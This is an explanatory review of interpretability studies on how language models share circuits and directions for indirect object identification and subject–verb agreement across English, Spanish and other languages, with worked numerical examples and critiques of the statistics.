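In GPT-2 Small, this produced two clearly separate groups, one for each name order. The difference was especially clear in name-mover head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0). Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each group and added up the signals that this head received at the final word. The cosine between the two sums was negative, so the signals pointed in partly opposite directions even though the head had the same role in both groups. For the signals at the tokens the head could attend to, the cosine between the sums was near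 0.

The traces suggest why. When the answer comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly" instead of "Jack". When the answer comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Other signals are the same in both cases. For example, five MLPs mark the right name as a proper noun in either order.

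Head 9.9 could be expected to receive somewhat different signals, because swapping the names reverses the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in the output of the S-inhibition heads. ACC++ adds that the components supplying these signals also differ. Different heads can also receive similar signals. For example, a signal that head 3.2 receives in one circuit closely matches one that head 4.7 receives in the other. Comparing only lists of heads would miss both kinds of change.

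The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the signals themselves. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote the descriptions for the two circuits above after reading passages in which each signal was strong. In a larger automated test with other models, a judge model tried to tell such passages from random ones using only the description. Its median accuracy was 70% for signals in GPT-2 Small and 60% for those in Gemma-2 2B, where chance was 50%. "Second item in a parallel pair" is therefore only a plausible label for what the signal means.

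In Pythia-160M, by contrast, circuits grouped by the wording of the template and hardly at all by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they did not group cleanly by either. So even within one language, how much an IOI circuit depends on the prompt varies between models.

Prompts in separate groups can also have similar circuits. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for two templates, one with "working at the store" and the other with "commuting to the station". The circuits were highly similar, with mostly the same heads receiving the same signals. One difference was that head 4.5, which detects the repeated name in both prompts, also responded to the repeated "to" in the second. A small difference is enough to put prompts of one kind in their own group if it occurs in all of them. This matters for comparing languages because translation changes which small words a sentence repeats.

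### Shared heads and language-specific signals in four languages

For the multilingual experiment, Franco and colleagues wrote 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts used the same four templates in each language, in both name orders, with names natural to that language. The restaurant template, for example, reads "When Jack and Kelly went to the restaurant, Jack gave a drink to" in English and "Cuando … y … fueron al restaurante, … le dio una bebida a" in Spanish. They traced the circuits in Gemma-2 2B and mGPT, a multilingual GPT-style model.

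In both models, the circuits for all four languages shared most of their heads and MLPs. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in BLOOM, but no second task was tested, so it is unclear how many of the shared components the models would use for any task.

The signals were less uniform. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each name order, by language. An English prompt and a French prompt with the answer in the same position thus generally had more similar circuits than two English prompts with the answer in different positions. That would be hard to explain if the model had a separate IOI circuit for each language. But translation also made a consistent difference, since circuits with the same name order still grouped by language. Spanish and Portuguese prompts were the most mixed.

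In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language, not by name order. This fits the English results, where name order also did not clearly separate Gemma's circuits. Name order had the larger effect in mGPT but not in Gemma, so the mGPT result can't be taken as a general rule about multilingual models.

Franco and colleagues conclude that the models reuse components across languages but often route language-specific signals through them. The evidence for language-specific signals is less direct. Their measure of distance counts a mismatch when two circuits use different connections, and also when they use different directions on the same connection. Circuits could therefore group by language partly because the shared heads are connected differently. The measure also treats any two directions as completely different, even if the model would behave almost the same with either. These traces also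 can't show whether a French signal would work in an English sentence.

Wording could also explain some of the differences. In the restaurant template, the English prompt repeats its final word, "to" ("went to", "a drink to"), while the other three languages use a contracted form for the first one ("al" in Spanish, "au" in French and "ao" in Portuguese). In the library template, only the Spanish and French prompts repeat their final word ("llegaron a la biblioteca … un libro a"). In Pythia, repeating "to" in English prompts was enough to change the circuit. Spanish also adds the pronoun "le" before the verb, which English doesn't. Some signals that look specific to a language may therefore be responses to the particular words in these four templates, and more varied templates in each language would help tell the two apart.

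### Do related languages have more similar circuits?

The mixing of Spanish and Portuguese suggests that circuits might be more similar when languages are more closely related. To test this, Franco and colleagues calculated an average circuit distance for each pair of languages, using 142 to 193 pairs of prompts with the same template and name order. They compared these averages with distances from URIEL+, a database that describes languages by features such as word order, sounds and family membership. Its syntactic distance measures how much two languages differ in grammar, and its genetic distance measures how far apart they are in the family tree.

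| Correlation of circuit distance with | mGPT | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Genetic distance | 0.88 | 0.84 |

These correlations are high, but each is based on only six points, because four languages form six pairs. Three pairs compare English, a Germanic language, with a Romance language, and the other three compare two Romance languages. If the English circuits differ from the rest for any reason, all three English pairs will have large circuit distances. These pairs also have large genetic distances, so the correlation will be high even if relatedness has no influence on the circuits.

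The following invented distances show how strong this effect can be:

| Pair | Distance between languages | Distance between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 10 | 8 |
| English–French | 9 | 9 |
| English–Portuguese | 8 | 10 |
| Spanish–French | 4 | 2 |
| French–Portuguese | 3 | 3 |
| Spanish–Portuguese | 2 | 4 |

Within both the three English pairs and the three Romance pairs, the circuits are more similar the more distant the languages are, which is the reverse of the order expected from relatedness. But the overall correlation is still about the same as the real correlations. Both columns have a mean of 6, the products of the differences from it add up to 50, and the squared differences in each column add up to 58, so the correlation is 50/58 = 0.86.

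Franco and colleagues calculated p-values with an exhaustive permutation test, which tries every way of shuffling the data and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Shuffling the six distances gives 720 arrangements but treats the distances as independent. They aren't, because a single peculiarity of the English circuits would affect three of them at once. Shuffling the names of the four languages respects this dependence but gives only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04.

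If the only real pattern is that English differs from the other three languages, the evidence is weaker still. Six of the 24 arrangements leave English in its place, so there is a one-in-four chance that the language with unusual circuits would by chance be the one from a different branch of the family. If Spanish and Portuguese also have the most similar circuits of the three Romance pairs, as their mixing in mGPT suggests, the chance of matching the family tree this well falls to one in twelve.

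Because the same trend appears in two models, it is less likely to be an accident of one model's training, but it could still have a cause the models share. Both were tested on the same prompts, so an oddity in the English templates could set English apart in both. English also often makes up the largest share of a model's training data, which might give it more specialised signals regardless of its language family.

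The syntactic and genetic correlations are not independent evidence, since related languages tend to have similar grammar. Franco and colleagues also tested four other kinds of distance between languages, based on sounds, sound inventories, geography and a combination of features, and found no significant correlation with any of them in Gemma-2 2B. They describe all these results as suggestive because there are so few language pairs.

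A better test would include several languages from each of several families, so that no single language could produce the correlation. It would also include unrelated languages with similar grammar, to separate the effect of ancestry from that of structure. Gidi and colleagues compared subject–verb agreement in 29 languages and found that sharing depended more on whether languages perform the same grammatical operation than on whether they belong to the same broad class.

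## Subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish: one direction for number

In indirect object identification (IOI), multilingual models used mostly the same heads in every language but sent partly different signals through them. The signal for subject–verb agreement is simpler because it only has to encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used English sentences to find such a signal in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and then used it to change the verb form the model chose in Spanish.

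### Counting shared neurons

In earlier work, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) looked for single neurons rather than signals. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* compared two multilingual models. XGLM is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it, like all the models discussed so far. Multilingual BERT is a masked model, which fills in a blank from the words on both sides. They also tested separate BERT-type models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, but they did not test Spanish.

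Their neuron counts suggest that a "neuron" here is one entry in the vector a layer outputs, rather than a unit inside an MLP. They count 9,984 neurons in multilingual BERT, which equals 13 vectors of 768 entries.

For a prompt with a singular subject, such as "The doctor near the cars", they divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one:

y = p(observe) / p(observes)

They then gave one neuron the value it would have if the subject were "doctors", left the other neurons unchanged, and calculated the relative change in y:

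effect = (y after / y before) − 1

If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, y is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. If changing the neuron raises y to 0.25, its effect is 0.25 / 0.20 − 1 = 0.25. A positive effect means the neuron helps the verb agree with its subject.

Which neurons affected agreement depended on whether other words separated the subject from the verb. Sentences like "The athlete investigates" produced one pattern of effects across the layers, and sentences with a prepositional phrase or relative clause in between produced another. Both patterns appeared in every language. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the models have two agreement mechanisms or one mechanism whose output they use in two ways.

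The comparison between languages used the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and sentence type. The overlap between languages was significantly above chance for all sentence types in XGLM, but mostly not in multilingual BERT. Even in XGLM, most of the top neurons mattered in only one language.

Even a very small overlap can be statistically significant here. XGLM has 25,600 neurons, so two random sets of 30 would share at least one neuron only about 3.5% of the time, and a single shared neuron would pass the usual 5% threshold. In multilingual BERT, which is smaller, the chance is 8.6%, so significance would require two shared neurons. This difference may explain part of the contrast between the models.

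The count could also understate how much the languages share. When Mueller and colleagues swapped the English nouns and verbs for shorter, more common ones, the top neurons changed noticeably although the grammar was the same, so some of the difference between English and French may come from the particular words. Thirty neurons are also only 0.1% of those in XGLM. When Mueller and colleagues tested agreement across a relative clause, changing more neurons increased the effect with almost every added batch, so the information seems to be spread over most of the model. If grammatical number is a direction that runs through thousands of entries, small differences can decide which 30 rank highest, even when two languages use nearly the same direction.

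### The circuit in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Gemma 2B partly because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, enough to include many whole Spanish words. Activation patching on English prompts like "The executive that embarrassed the managers" showed that number takes the following route:

1. In the early layers, the information is at the subject noun. Patching the residual stream there changes the verb the model prefers.
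2. In the middle layers, some of it reaches "that" and "embarrassed".
3. At layer 13, attention brings it to the last position, where the model has to predict the verb. Head 7 in this layer, L13H7, has the largest effect of any head.
4. The MLPs from layer 13 onwards turn it into a preference for one verb form. They account for most of the direct contribution to the logit difference, and MLP13 contributes the most.

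In layer 17, L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun and makes the correct verb more likely, while L17H7 makes it less likely. L13H7 spreads its attention widely over the prompt, so it may get some of its information about number from words that have already received it from the subject. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not trace that step.

Within MLP13, most of the contribution comes from one neuron, number 2069. Gemma's MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, x:

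neuron = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

The activation function g leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to 0. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron's value can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, if the first factor is 2, a second factor of 1.5 gives a value of 3, and a second factor of −1.5 gives −3. The sign determines whether the neuron's output vector is added to the stream or subtracted from it.

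Neuron 2069 promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and singular forms such as "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. To test whether L13H7 controls this sign, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights, w_in. It was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Several other influential MLP neurons responded to the head similarly.

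For the English and Spanish verbs in the experiments, the neuron's sign matches the number of the verb. On its negative side, however, it also promotes a few rarer plural forms from languages other than English, such as Spanish "continúan" and Italian "sembrano", so it does not separate singular from plural perfectly.

### The same components in Spanish

For the Spanish prompts, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used GPT-4 to generate nouns and verbs, then removed any that Gemma splits into several tokens. They built sentences in the same style as the English ones and repeated the patching. As in English, information about number reached the last position at layer 13. L13H7 and L17H4 supported the correct verb, L17H7 opposed it, and MLP13 had the largest total effect of the MLPs, also as in English. The clearest difference was that MLP17 contributed more in Spanish, where some of its neurons promote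 non-English verb forms.

This is good evidence that the most important components overlap, but the Spanish task covers only a small part of Spanish agreement. The verbs are forms of "to be" and "to have", which are very common and irregular. Mueller and colleagues caution that models may compute agreement quite differently for regular verbs, which may be split into a stem token and an ending. The prompts also contrast only "he/she" forms with "they" forms, a distinction that English makes too, so they can't show whether the model uses the same circuit to choose between "hablo" ("I speak") and "hablas" ("you speak"), where English uses the same verb form.

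All the sentences also have a relative clause between the subject and the verb. Given what Mueller and colleagues found in other models, Gemma might partly rely on different neurons when the verb directly follows its subject.

### From the head's output to a direction

L13H7's output is a vector with many dimensions, and only some of its content concerns number. To find that part, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary the most, called the first principal component or PC1. PCA does this without any labels showing which sentences are plural.

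Here is an invented example in which the head's output has only two dimensions and PC1 is (0.6, 0.8):

| Subject | Output minus average | Position along PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, sentence 1 | (−3.4, −3.7) | −5 |
| Singular, sentence 2 | (−2.6, −4.3) | −5 |
| Plural, sentence 1 | (2.6, 4.3) | 5 |
| Plural, sentence 2 | (3.4, 3.7) | 5 |

The last column is the dot product of the output with PC1. For the first sentence, it is −3.4 × 0.6 − 3.7 × 0.8 = −5. The outputs also differ slightly in a second direction, but that difference is unrelated to grammatical number.

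The real outputs of L13H7 behaved in much the same way. PC1 clearly separated singular from plural subjects, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the head writes number along a single direction. The sentences came from one template and half had plural subjects, which helped by making number one of the main things that varied. In more varied text, the head's largest variation might come from something else. PCA also can't rule out smaller traces of number in other directions.

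### Changing Spanish verbs with the English direction

If the direction carries number in both languages, then moving the head's output along it should change the verb in both. Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated PC1 from English sentences only. While the model read a Spanish prompt, they changed the output of L13H7 at the last position:

new output = output ± α · PC1(English)

PC1 has length 1, so α sets the size of the change. The researchers chose α using a separate set of examples. In the invented example, adding α times PC1 with α = 10 moves the first singular output from (−3.4, −3.7) to (2.6, 4.3), which is exactly the output for a plural subject. Its position along PC1 goes from −5 to 5, and its component perpendicular to PC1 stays the same.

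Adding the English direction to Spanish prompts with a singular subject made the model prefer the plural verb on average. Subtracting it from prompts with a plural subject made the model prefer the singular verb. The change was fairly specific. In one example, the ten most probable next tokens included the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" before the intervention and the plural forms "son" and "eran" afterwards. Most of the other tokens, such as "de", "se" and "en", stayed in the top ten.

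This is stronger evidence than the overlap in components, because the English direction also worked in Spanish. Later components must respond to it while the model reads Spanish and convert it into Spanish verb forms, which they could not do if it only selected "has" or "have".

But the test doesn't establish that L13H7 normally writes Spanish number along the direction it uses for English. The head might write it along a different direction, with the later neurons responding to both. A large enough push along the English direction could still flip the verb in that case. To rule this out, researchers could delete the part of the head's output that lies along the English direction and check whether Spanish agreement fails. They could also calculate the cosine between the two languages' directions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report neither test, and they don't compare the English direction with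 random ones of the same length.

Steering also doesn't show that the whole circuit is shared. It starts at the output of L13H7, so it bypasses every step that carries number information to that head. Those steps could differ between the languages. Spanish marks number on the article as well as the noun ("el ejecutivo", "los ejecutivos"), while English "the" never changes, so the model may detect a plural subject earlier or through different heads in Spanish. A full test would keep only the English circuit intact and measure its faithfulness on Spanish prompts.

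### Other models

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the search in two related models, Gemma 7B and the second-generation Gemma-2 2B. Each has one head that plays the part of L13H7:

| Model | Main head | PC1 separates singular and plural | English direction applied to Spanish prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | L13H7 | Yes | Flips the verb both ways |
| Gemma-2 2B | L19H3 | Yes | Flips plural to singular, but only weakens the preference for the singular |
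| Gemma 7B | L22H6 | Yes | Not reported |

One possible reason for the incomplete flip in Gemma-2 2B is that other heads also carry number to the last position. Steering L19H3 would leave their signals in place, and these could be enough to keep the verb singular.

Franco and colleagues found that circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-2 2B grouped by language, but their measure counted any two different directions as a mismatch. Steering with the English direction can work in Spanish if it is close enough to the direction the model uses there. Grammatical number may also be easier to share across the two languages, since both have only singular and plural.

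The three Gemma models have the same developer and similar designs, so the result they share may not hold for other models. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four models from other families: mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two sizes of Llama 3.2. The test covered number agreement in twelve languages, including English and Spanish, with prompts such as "The man near the cabinet".

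Instead of using PCA, they trained a direction, a, to control the verb in one language. In another language, they took a singular and a plural sentence and swapped the amount of content along that direction:

new = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here, b is the residual stream for the edited sentence, and s is the stream for the sentence with the other grammatical number. If the singular sentence has a value of −5 along the direction and the plural one has 5, the swap adds 10 times a, as in the steering example. But if Spanish singular and plural sentences had the same value along the English direction, the swap would do nothing. So the swap can work only if the model encodes number in the other language at least partly along the same direction. Steering with a freely chosen α does not require this.

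On average, directions trained on one language also changed the verb in other languages, and this effect was significantly larger than in the controls. One control measured the effect of the same directions on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and another applied directions trained for other grammatical tasks. Directions trained on one verb, such as "is/are", also worked on others, such as "has/have", so they don't depend entirely on particular words.

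These results make it much less likely that a shared number direction is specific to Gemma. However, they are averages over many language pairs, with no separate result for English and Spanish. Boguraev and colleagues also note that their method shows that a feature affects the model's output but doesn't reveal the full mechanism that processes it.

### From two languages to many

English and Spanish are related, share an alphabet and both distinguish singular from plural verbs, so they are an easy case for sharing a circuit. A model might well handle a more distant pair differently. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared 90 languages in Gemma-3-4B, a later model in the same family. For each language, they selected the 1% of entries in the residual stream that best distinguished sentences with correct number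 agreement from those with errors. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of these entries, but some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none.

An overlap of 0 does not establish that the mechanisms are separate, because this method has the same weakness as counting the top 30 neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that looking at directions instead of single entries might reveal structure that their analysis misses. There is more evidence of sharing in attention heads. Gidi and colleagues found partly shared agreement heads across 29 languages and five model families, although they did not test MLPs.

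### Shared features for grammatical concepts

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared directions in 23 languages, and for tense, gender and other concepts as well as number. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers designed it for these 23 languages. In each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the middle layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of directions, called features:

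x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

The directions v₁, v₂ and so on are fixed, b is a constant vector, and each f measures how active a feature is. Training keeps most of these activations at 0 for any given token. The features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which tend to respond to many unrelated things.

Brinkmann and colleagues then trained a separate classifier, or probe, for each concept in each language. One probe might detect plural number in French from the model's internal vectors. For each probe, they identified the 32 features that most influenced its output. The overlap between languages for the same concept was as high as 50%, which would mean that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

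For comparison, the multilingual features for different concepts overlapped by only 14% on average. But some concepts were hard to separate. Singular number and masculine gender, for example, shared 41% of their features. Many languages mark the two together, as in the French pronoun "il". A feature that several languages share for number may therefore represent more than number.

To see how much the probes depended on shared features, they removed every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the probes' performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it almost as much, to 64%. They chose this quarter by how strongly each feature affected the probes as well as by how many languages it served, so the small difference between 61% and 64% could be partly due to picking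 the strongest features.

A probe can also rely on information that the model doesn't use. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the features affect what Llama-3-8B writes when it translates between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one feature per concept by hand, such as one for plural number. During translation, they set that feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation and checked whether the output changed, for example from singular to plural. They ran 64 examples in each setting and used the probes to judge the translations.

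Changing a single feature often flipped the intended concept and rarely affected the others, though for some concepts one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the activation for each concept and language, and some attempts produced degenerate text. Activations far outside the normal range can produce changes that the feature would not cause in ordinary use, so these translations are weaker evidence than a swap between two real sentences.

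The features themselves are also in some doubt. Boguraev and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders because other researchers had found that these can produce seemingly interpretable features from untrained models, and different features when retrained on the same data. Even if the shared features are real, Brinkmann and colleagues examined only one layer, so they didn't identify the heads that write a plural feature or the neurons that respond to it. Those heads and neurons could still differ between languages.

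## Which languages share an agreement circuit

English and Spanish verbs both distinguish singular from plural, so a model can use one number signal for both languages. Many other languages mark more on the verb, and some mark nothing. Gidi and colleagues tested whether such differences predict which languages share attention heads. They patched heads in 29 languages and six models: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Of the 29 languages, 24 conjugate their verbs, including French, Hindi, Finnish and Turkish. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, the verb never changes in the tested contrasts, and English falls between the two groups.

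### One prompt in 29 languages

Each prompt names a verb and a subject, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the pronoun. The researchers tested four pronoun pairs, each in both directions: "I" and singular "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they".

In the conjugating languages, the researchers kept a verb only if its two forms differed in just the last token. For example, if a tokenizer splits the Spanish forms "meto" and "metes" into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", the prompt can include "met" and the model only has to predict the ending. If it splits "conozco" and "conoces" into "con" + "oz" + "co" and "con" + "oces", the forms differ before the last token, so the pair is excluded. The researchers also removed every prompt that the model got wrong, and excluded a language from a model's results if fewer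 than 50 prompts remained. This reduced the list from 34 languages to 29. They then patched 50 prompts per contrast.

These filters make the patching results easier to interpret, but they limit what the results cover. Verbs with a changing stem, like "conocer", are more likely to drop out, so much of the remaining data tests a choice between endings. The prompt also resembles a heading in a grammar book, so the model may process it partly with heads that help it continue conjugation tables. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the same heads may not handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

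### Two ways to score a head

The researchers scored each head with two measures. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the right form, meaning the form that fits the clean prompt:

target-logit recovery = average of (patched logit − corrupted logit)

Minimal-pair recovery uses the logit difference, Δ, between the form that fits the clean prompt and the form that fits the corrupted one:

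minimal-pair recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted + ε)

Each Δ is an average over prompts, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the usual recovery score for a patched head.

The two measures can disagree about the same head. In this invented example, the clean prompt calls for "meto" and the corrupted one for "metes":

| Run | Logit of "o" | Logit of "es" | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
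|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13 | 8 | – | 1 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A patched | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Head B patched | 11 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Head C patched | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Target-logit recovery gives heads A and B the same score, although head B raises the logits of both endings equally and so doesn't affect which one the model ranks higher. It also fails to detect head C, which only suppresses the wrong ending.

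Minimal-pair recovery requires two different verb forms, so Gidi and colleagues used it only to compare conjugating languages. Target-logit recovery requires one form and covers all 29 languages.

### How much conjugating languages share

For each model, contrast and direction, the researchers correlated the heads' absolute scores between every two languages that had results. Among conjugating languages, minimal-pair recovery gave a mean correlation of 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The means for the individual contrasts were:

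| Contrast | Marked on regular English verbs? | Mean correlation (one direction, then the other) |
|---|---|---|
| I / you (one person) | No | 0.69, 0.63 |
| I / he | Yes | 0.60, 0.64 |
| we / they | No | 0.52, 0.50 |
| he / they | Yes | 0.54, 0.56 |

The contrast between "I" and "you" had the highest average, although regular English verbs have the same form for both. The models therefore probably don't just reuse a circuit for the English "-s" in other languages. However, English does mark this contrast in the verb "be", with "am" and "are".

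The correlations vary widely around their average of 0.59. One standard deviation either side runs from 0.27 to 0.91, so some pairs of languages rely on nearly the same heads and others on mostly different ones. Gidi and colleagues found positive correlations throughout most of each model family's results, so the average is not due to a few closely related pairs. But their 11,622 comparisons come from only 24 languages and six models. Because each language appears in hundreds of comparisons, they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated comparisons would.

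It is also unclear how much of the 0.59 correlation is specific to agreement. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, and Gidi and colleagues did not test a second task. A useful control would swap the same pronouns but have the model produce something other than a verb, such as the matching possessive ("my" or "your"). If the scores for the possessive in Spanish correlated at 0.5 with those for the verb in Italian, most of the shared heads would probably carry the pronoun's person whatever the task.

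Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar overlap within English between subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement ("these books") and agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the girl … herself"). On average across seven models, these types of agreement shared 15–23% of their most responsive residual-stream entries with one another, but only 6–8% with other grammatical phenomena. A head that two languages share for subject–verb agreement may therefore also serve other kinds of agreement.

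Under target-logit recovery, the conjugating languages were less similar and the correlations varied more. Gidi and colleagues infer that models share the circuitry for choosing an inflection more than the circuitry for predicting the right form in general. The choice of metric may explain part of the gap, because if patching a head raises or lowers the logits of all verb endings equally, target-logit recovery changes but the logit difference does not.

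### Where the verb never changes

Target-logit recovery is the only measure that can be used to compare conjugating with non-conjugating languages. In every model family, scores were much more similar between two conjugating languages than between a conjugating and a non-conjugating one. Similarity among the non-conjugating languages was also fairly low. Gidi and colleagues conclude that circuit sharing depends on whether the task requires the same grammatical operation in each language.

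Noise could produce a similar gap. In Spanish, changing "yo" (I) to "tú" (you) greatly lowers the score of "meto", so patching has a large drop to reverse. In Swedish, the verb stays "talar" when "jag" (I) changes to "du" (you), so its score may hardly change. The heads' scores would then be close to zero and depend mostly on which 50 prompts were used.

The effect on the correlation is roughly:

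expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A language's reliability is the correlation between its head scores from two separate samples of prompts. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8 for every pair of languages, and that the reliability is 0.9 for conjugating languages but only 0.3 for the others:

| Pair | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Spanish–Italian | 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.72 |
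| Spanish–Swedish | 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.42 |
| Swedish–Chinese | 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.24 |

In this example, the model shares its attention heads equally across all four languages, but a researcher would see a sharp divide between the languages that conjugate verbs and those that don't.

If noise were the only cause, pairs of non-conjugating languages should also have the lowest correlations. But Gidi and colleagues found the lowest correlations in pairs with one language from each group, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. However, three of the six non-conjugating pairs come from Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are closely related and have nearly identical prompts. The prompt begins "Böjning av verbet" in Swedish and "Bøyning av verbet" in Norwegian. This similarity could raise the group's average enough to hide the effect of noise.

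A second sample of 50 prompts per language would largely settle the matter by showing how reliable each language's scores are. An average of about 1,500 prompts passed the filters for each language and model, so most languages had more than enough for a second sample.

### English with and without "-s"

English allows a comparison within one language because its verb changes in the contrasts "I/he" and "he/they" but not in "I/you" or "we/they". In all six models, English was more similar to the conjugating languages when its verb changed. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

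The amount of English training data, the wording of the prompt and the ancestry of English can't explain this result, because they are the same in both conditions. Languages in general also don't seem to have more similar circuits for the contrasts that English marks. Under minimal-pair recovery, the correlations among conjugating languages average 0.59 both for those contrasts and for the ones English doesn't mark.

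Noise is still a problem in this comparison, though. The English verb stays the same between "I" and "you", so patching may have as little to recover as in Swedish. When the verb changes from "speak" to "speaks", the effect is larger and the scores are more reliable. English would then look more similar to Spanish even if the model used the same heads for all four contrasts.

### Do the shared heads do the same job?

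Gidi and colleagues also compared how the heads in both languages' top 20 divide their attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and all other tokens. The average similarity between conjugating languages was 0.93, which they take as evidence that the heads route information similarly.

This number is hard to interpret without a baseline. The averages for whole groups of heads show why:

| Top 20 heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Other tokens |
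|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating languages (minimal-pair recovery) | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Non-conjugating languages (target-logit recovery) | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

The cosine similarity between these two rows is 0.985 and their Pearson correlation is 0.97, although Gidi and colleagues present heads in the two types of language as clearly different. They don't specify which measure they used for the 0.93, but the two groups are more similar than that on either one.

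Averages over many heads are smoother than the profiles of single heads, so 0.985 isn't the right baseline. A fair baseline would be the similarity between randomly paired heads in the same test, which Gidi and colleagues don't report. Comparing each unimportant head with itself across languages would also help, because a head might always attend to the same part of these prompts whether or not it contributes to agreement.

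The difference in attention to the pronoun is more informative than the similarity score. The most important heads gave the pronoun about 29% of their attention in conjugating languages, whichever measure selected them, but only 18% in non-conjugating ones. This fits the idea that agreement heads bring information forward from the pronoun and that Swedish and Chinese don't need them. But if noise largely determines the top 20 heads in Swedish, many of them will be ordinary heads that don't attend especially to the pronoun.

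### Moving grammatical features between languages

Every patch in this experiment copies an output between two prompts in the same language, so a shared head could still send different signals in Spanish and Finnish. Boguraev and colleagues tested the signals directly, by swapping the content along a direction they had trained in another language. Besides number agreement, they tested two other constructions:

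| Construction | English example | Number of languages |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man near the cabinet" → "is"; "The men near the cabinet" → "are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James lied because" → "he"; "Mary lied because" → "she" | 13 |
| Filler–gap | "I know that she saw" → "the"; "I know what she saw" → full stop | 7 |

In the filler–gap construction, "what" is the object of "saw", so the sentence can end after the verb, whereas with "that" the verb still needs an object. The study covers 15 languages, seven of them (English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian) in all three constructions.

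The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a separate direction for each layer at several positions in the sentence, then tested each direction on 100 unseen sentence pairs. The score rises when the swap makes the new answer more likely and the old one less likely. For each position, they compared the best scores across layers.

As with number, the directions for the other two constructions had significantly larger effects in other languages than in the controls, in all four models. Early layers had the largest effects at the beginning of the sentence and late layers near the end. This fits the route that Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced for number in Gemma 2B.

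The templates are translations of one another, so a direction trained on "man" and "men" might work in Bulgarian only because the model aligns these words with their translations, not because it encodes number in general. Boguraev and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The number directions also worked with new verbs. Transfer was stronger between grammatically similar languages, which they would not expect from word-by-word translation.

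Neither reason is conclusive. The test with new verbs kept the same subject phrases, so the direction could still depend on those nouns. Boguraev and colleagues also found that similar languages tend to have more words with a common origin, and the model might align such words more closely. In the filler–gap construction, transfer to new answers was mostly not significantly better than transfer to random words.

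DAS can also overfit to a narrow range of sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, which studied filler–gap sentences and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. By contrast, the mechanisms they found with activation patching also worked on new kinds of sentences. Overfitting to English sentences would make transfer to another language less likely, so it doesn't easily explain the successful transfers. But success on translated templates doesn't guarantee that the same direction would control agreement in natural text.

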